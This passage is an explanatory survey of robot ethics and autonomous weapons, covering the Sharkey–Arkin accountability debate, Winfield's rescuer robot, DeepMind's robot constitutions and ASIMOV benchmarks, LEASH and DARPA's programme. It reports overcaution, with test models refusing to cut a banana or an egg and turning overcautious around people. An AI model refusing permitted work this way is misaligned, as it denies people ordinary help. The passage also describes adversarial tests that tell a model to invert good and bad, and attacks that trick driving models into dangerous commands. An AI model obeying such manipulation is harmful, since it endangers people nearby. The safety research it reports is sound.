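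Sharkey argued that a robot cannot be held accountable, and that it would be hard to decide which person should be. The fault could lie not only with the commander who sent it but also with the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it. Somebody could also claim that the enemy had tampered with it. Sharkey feared that more civilians would be in danger if nobody had to answer for their deaths.

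Arkin agreed that a robot could not bear responsibility and wrote that a human always must. He would hold scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders or soldiers accountable for violations, and he tried to build this accountability into the software. His architecture included a "responsibility advisor" to inform operators of their responsibility for using the robot, and the governor would block any attack until someone had accepted that responsibility.

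This would make it easier to find out who authorised a mission, but it would not settle whether that person deserved the blame for, say, a flaw in the perception software they could not have discovered. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman gave a different reply, arguing that trials are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. They warned that insisting on individual criminal liability might block machines that would reduce civilian harm. Sharkey disagreed, writing that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option".

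### Ban or moratorium

In 2012 Sharkey called for a total global ban on the development of autonomous lethal targeting. He wanted the ban in place before the weapons existed, because arming an autonomous robot might be a fairly simple last step. The United States had already armed the Predator drone in February 2001. He modeled the ban on the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which coalitions of campaign groups had helped bring about. The United States, Russia and China had not signed them, but Sharkey noted that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since.

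Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban. Under a moratorium, nobody would deploy autonomous weapons until they met international standards. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, had called for one in an April 2013 report, and Arkin supported him. Arkin thought a ban was premature, since research might show that robots protected civilians better. He also thought it would be unenforceable, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Even so, he wrote that he would not oppose removing the weapons from the battlefield if international society wanted it.

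So neither man wanted armies to deploy such robots yet. Arkin's moratorium could end if test results were good enough, but Sharkey also wanted a ban because he thought humans should make the moral decisions and keep direct control of lethal force.

Governments have adopted neither remedy internationally. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed such negotiations before a week-long conference in Geneva that November.

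The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists accused the United States of resisting stronger language and said that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

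## What machines built since then show

In 2014 Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and two colleagues reported on a robot that follows something close to the First Law, including the clause about inaction. In their experiment, a second small robot stood in for a human, and a marked-off area of the laboratory floor stood in for a hole. The first robot left its own path to stop the second from entering the marked area.

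### Winfield's robot

The rescuer robot predicts the results of its possible actions before it chooses one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that does this a consequence engine. It uses the position and heading of each robot to simulate the next ten seconds for about 30 actions the rescuer could take. In the simulation, the robot standing in for the human keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed. The engine repeats the simulation every half second with updated positions, so its errors shrink as the two robots approach each other.

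The software then rates how dangerous each outcome would be for the robot and for the human. The paper illustrates this with four actions and a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot and the human collide |
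| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Under Winfield's rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the human would be equally safe whatever it did. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, which here means turning right and risking a collision. Read literally, the First Law forbids the robot from either hitting the human or standing by, a contradiction that Winfield's rule avoids by comparing two numbers.

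With one human at risk, the robot succeeded in every run. It moved into the human's path, and the human's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The team then sent two humans towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the robot saved one human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The robot had enough time to save at least one human, but Winfield (2014) wrote in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that it sometimes "dithers". It set off towards one human, turned back when the engine detected danger to the other, and reached neither in time. The rescues depended largely on chance, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes led the robot to detect one human's danger first. The failures closely resemble Speedy's circling of the selenium in "Runaround". A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had later dealt with the problem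 in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. Winfield's team could have added a rule for choosing, but thought the rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

The designers supplied most of what Sharkey said a robot would lack. They decided which robot counted as human, and a laboratory tracking system located it. They told the rescuer where the hole was and programmed its model of the world in advance, so it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. They decided that falling into the hole was harm and was worse than a collision. The ten-second limit set how far ahead the rescuer had to look, which is one of the hardest questions about the inaction clause.

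The experiment therefore shows that a programmer can code a duty to rescue for a small world with one known hazard, but not that a robot could find the humans and hazards in a street. Winfield claimed only that the robot was "minimally ethical". The New Statesman described it as obeying the full First Law in at least one situation.

The same article describes a different approach, from AJung Moon and Ergun Calisgan at the University of British Columbia. They asked people what a robot delivering a package should do when somebody else was waiting for the only lift, which was small. If the delivery was not urgent, people thought the robot should let the person go first. If it was urgent, opinions varied more, but the most popular answer was that the robot should explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The researchers fed the answers to a learning algorithm, so they did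 not have to write a definition of politeness.

### Robot constitutions

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have since used far larger learning systems to apply rules written in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2009 question about how anyone could program laws that are in English. The paper's answer is a vision-language model, a system trained on text and images that can answer questions about a picture. Software places a list of rules, called a robot constitution, in front of each request to the model, so no programmer has to translate the rules into code.

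The DeepMind team mostly used AI models to generate its constitution, though people can also write one by hand, as Asimov in effect did. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. One model proposes a change to make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another model edits the picture. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software merges thousands of these rules into a list, omitting any that repeat or conflict with rules already on it, and people can review and edit the result.

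The team also had a model look for exceptions by inventing a case in which a rule gives a bad result, amending the rule to cover that case, and repeating the process. For the First Law, the model came up with a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation. It amended the law to require the robot to minimise harm instead, so the robot has to weigh one harm against another.

To apply a constitution, the model takes the rules, a picture, a description of the situation and an instruction as input, and outputs whether the instruction breaks the rules. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

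The team tested this on its ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions based on pictures, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the human one, so guessing gets about 50%. In a second, adversarial test, the team told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to obey any constitution it had. These are the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model:

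| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the rise in the paper's headline average, from 58.6% to 84.3%, comes from the adversarial test. In normal use, the best constitution added about four percentage points and the Three Laws added one and a half. This comparison is rough, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. On the injury questions alone, the Three Laws slightly lowered Gemini's score, from 89.7% to 87.6%, and slightly raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

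Training had already given the model most of its ability to tell a harmful instruction from a harmless one before anybody gave it a rule. The Three Laws worked fairly well because the model could already interpret them. When the team reversed the model's sense of good and bad, its score with the Three Laws fell by 20 points. Its score with the best constitution fell by only about 7, but that constitution was around 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, and slow for a robot to process.

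Adding exceptions did not reliably help either. Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made the Three Laws worse. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot also needs common sense to interpret one.

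### From verdicts to actions

A robot that gives the right verdict on an instruction may still do something dangerous. The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests some of the abilities a robot needs to get from a right verdict to a safe action. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that the leading models of September 2025 correctly named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Models also did worse with videos than with text, with a drop of 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

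Another part of the benchmark gives the model a rule about its own robot body. For example, it tells the model that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms, then asks it to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can lift. Depending on the model, the answers broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The 20-kilogram limit is exact, so the difficulty was in estimating weight from a picture and then sticking to the limit, not in the definition. Training on 200 examples gave one model a lower violation rate than any of the others, which suggests that at least part of the weakness is easy to fix.

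The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe steps, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it only once the area was clear. Stopping when someone is near is a useful safety rule of a much older kind, because it depends on distance and doesn't require the robot to work out what would harm the person.

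*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models controlling robot arms, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a real robot. The share of runs that caused or risked harm ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Every task contained a hazard or trap, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. But these are among the strongest models in the world, and they can explain why a phone shouldn't be put in water.

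Zhu and colleagues' remedy resembles Arkin's governor. A separate model checks the task, each action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper, before the robot carries it out. It scores each for safety and blocks any that score too low. The safety policy is written in ordinary language, and unlike the governor, the checking model analyzes the camera images itself. Harm fell for all six models, and four of them caused none in the tests with the real robot. Those results are encouraging, but 13 tasks are far too few to guarantee safety.

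### Recognising a case without a definition

Sharkey's critics can best answer him by pointing to trained systems. He asked for a clear definition of "civilian", but people learn what words like "harm" mean from examples rather than definitions, and a model can do something similar. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six leading models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. A robot following only the letter of the First Law would have had no reason to refuse, since the object was not a human being.

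The definition step of Sharkey's argument, as he stated it, fails because a programmer no longer has to turn "civilian" or "injure" into a list of conditions before a machine can apply the word. The rest of the argument still holds in part, because a machine that usually applies a word as people do can still get it wrong when it matters most.

Unfamiliar settings are one source of error. A model learns from the cases in its training data, and the laboratory tests show large drops in performance when models go from text to video or from answering to acting. Some of Zhu and colleagues' tasks include sudden events, such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. The researchers also found that some models became overcautious around people when controlling a real robot, though the same models had managed similar scenes in simulation. Moving from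 a kitchen to a battlefield would be a much larger change than moving from a simulated kitchen to a real one.

The tests also leave out many of the cases that worried Sharkey. Jindal and colleagues had five people label each written scenario and dropped those where the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases, where judgement is hardest. A model could score 92% on the remaining scenarios and still be of little help in a case like that of the marines and the coffin.

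Deception is harder still, because an enemy will look for the cases that a system gets wrong. Sermanet and colleagues used seven driving situations in which an attack had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command. A second model then checked the command against the camera images. It caught all seven with the best constitutions, but scored 71.4% with Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth. A model with no constitution also caught all seven when instructed to reason step by step and treat the situation as real.

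The team left out attacks in which the model had only text to judge by. If somebody asks a robot to deliver a cake and the box contains a bomb, no constitution will help unless the robot can reliably detect the bomb. Insurgents with a fake coffin would exploit the same weakness. A trained system might learn to suspect coffins, which is an advantage over a fixed rule, but it would then also suspect real mourners.

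Somebody also has to choose the rules and the examples. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for all robots, because laws and cultures differ. Their demonstration system rejected cutting an egg on the ground that it was a living thing, and they declined to call this a mistake, since people disagree about it too. A hospital and a factory can reasonably write different rules. In war, a side that wants to win writes the rules, and the people those rules should protect have no say in them.

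### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has begun to look for ways to test military systems on such questions. Its programme is also called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, but has no connection with Google's benchmark. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Their job is to find a way to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready to handle it, not to build weapons or write the software that controls them.

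The method is to break ethical values down into parts that a test can measure, as DARPA put it in its call for proposals, and then to generate many variations of a simulated scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, described a two-phase, 24-month programme. The December 2024 announcement came while the contractors were still developing prototypes, and it included no promise of a particular result. Programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

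That admission comes from the agency paying for the work, and it fits Sharkey's view that proportionality has no metric. A benchmark could still be useful without one. Comparing a machine's choices with those of experienced commanders would show whether the machine does as well as they do, though not whether they are right. DARPA measures success against "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel, and treats the commander's intent as important, so a system could score well by faithfully carrying out a bad plan.

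### How Sharkey's forecasts have fared

In 2009, Sharkey estimated that a machine that can tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, which means 2059 or later. He also doubted, in the New Statesman, that he would see ethical robots in his lifetime without "some sort of big breakthrough". The two forecasts are about different abilities, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more relevant to one than to the other.

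Recognition has improved far more than Sharkey's remarks of that period suggested it would. Models can now tell a hand from a banana on a chopping board and explain why only the banana should be cut. The small girl with the ice cream would probably be safe from a robot with one of these models and a good view of her. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gave the similar example of a civilian carrying golf clubs in a debate that the New Statesman quoted. Better vision now looks likely to largely solve that problem too.

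Telling friend from foe takes more than identifying objects, because fighters without uniforms look like civilians, and the difference may lie in what they did yesterday or intend to do next. The published tests of robots and models described above took place in kitchens, offices and simulations, so they can't show that a machine can do this in combat. Those tests don't yet prove Sharkey wrong, though fifty years now looks like a long time given how fast the models have improved.

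AI increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight, according to the opening of Jacobin's interview with Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). Armies already use such weapons, but that doesn't show that the weapons can tell friend from foe. Sharkey had always feared that armies would deploy them before the weapons could do so.

The record on judgement is mixed. Models agree with people about most clear cases of danger, which is more than Sharkey expected from robots with rules in words, and they don't need a programmer to list every exception. But they also drop phones into water and refuse to cut bananas. DARPA's contractors are trying to develop tests for questions such as whether a model would hold its fire at a funeral and notice when the funeral was a trick.

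Sharkey's forecast about his lifetime concerned moral agency, which is a separate matter. A moral agent would understand what it was doing and could answer for it. The tests above count how often a machine's verdict matches a person's or how often its actions cause harm. A machine could get a perfect score on both and still, in Sharkey's terms, be no more a moral agent than a thermostat is. Winfield similarly wrote that his own robot was not ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept.
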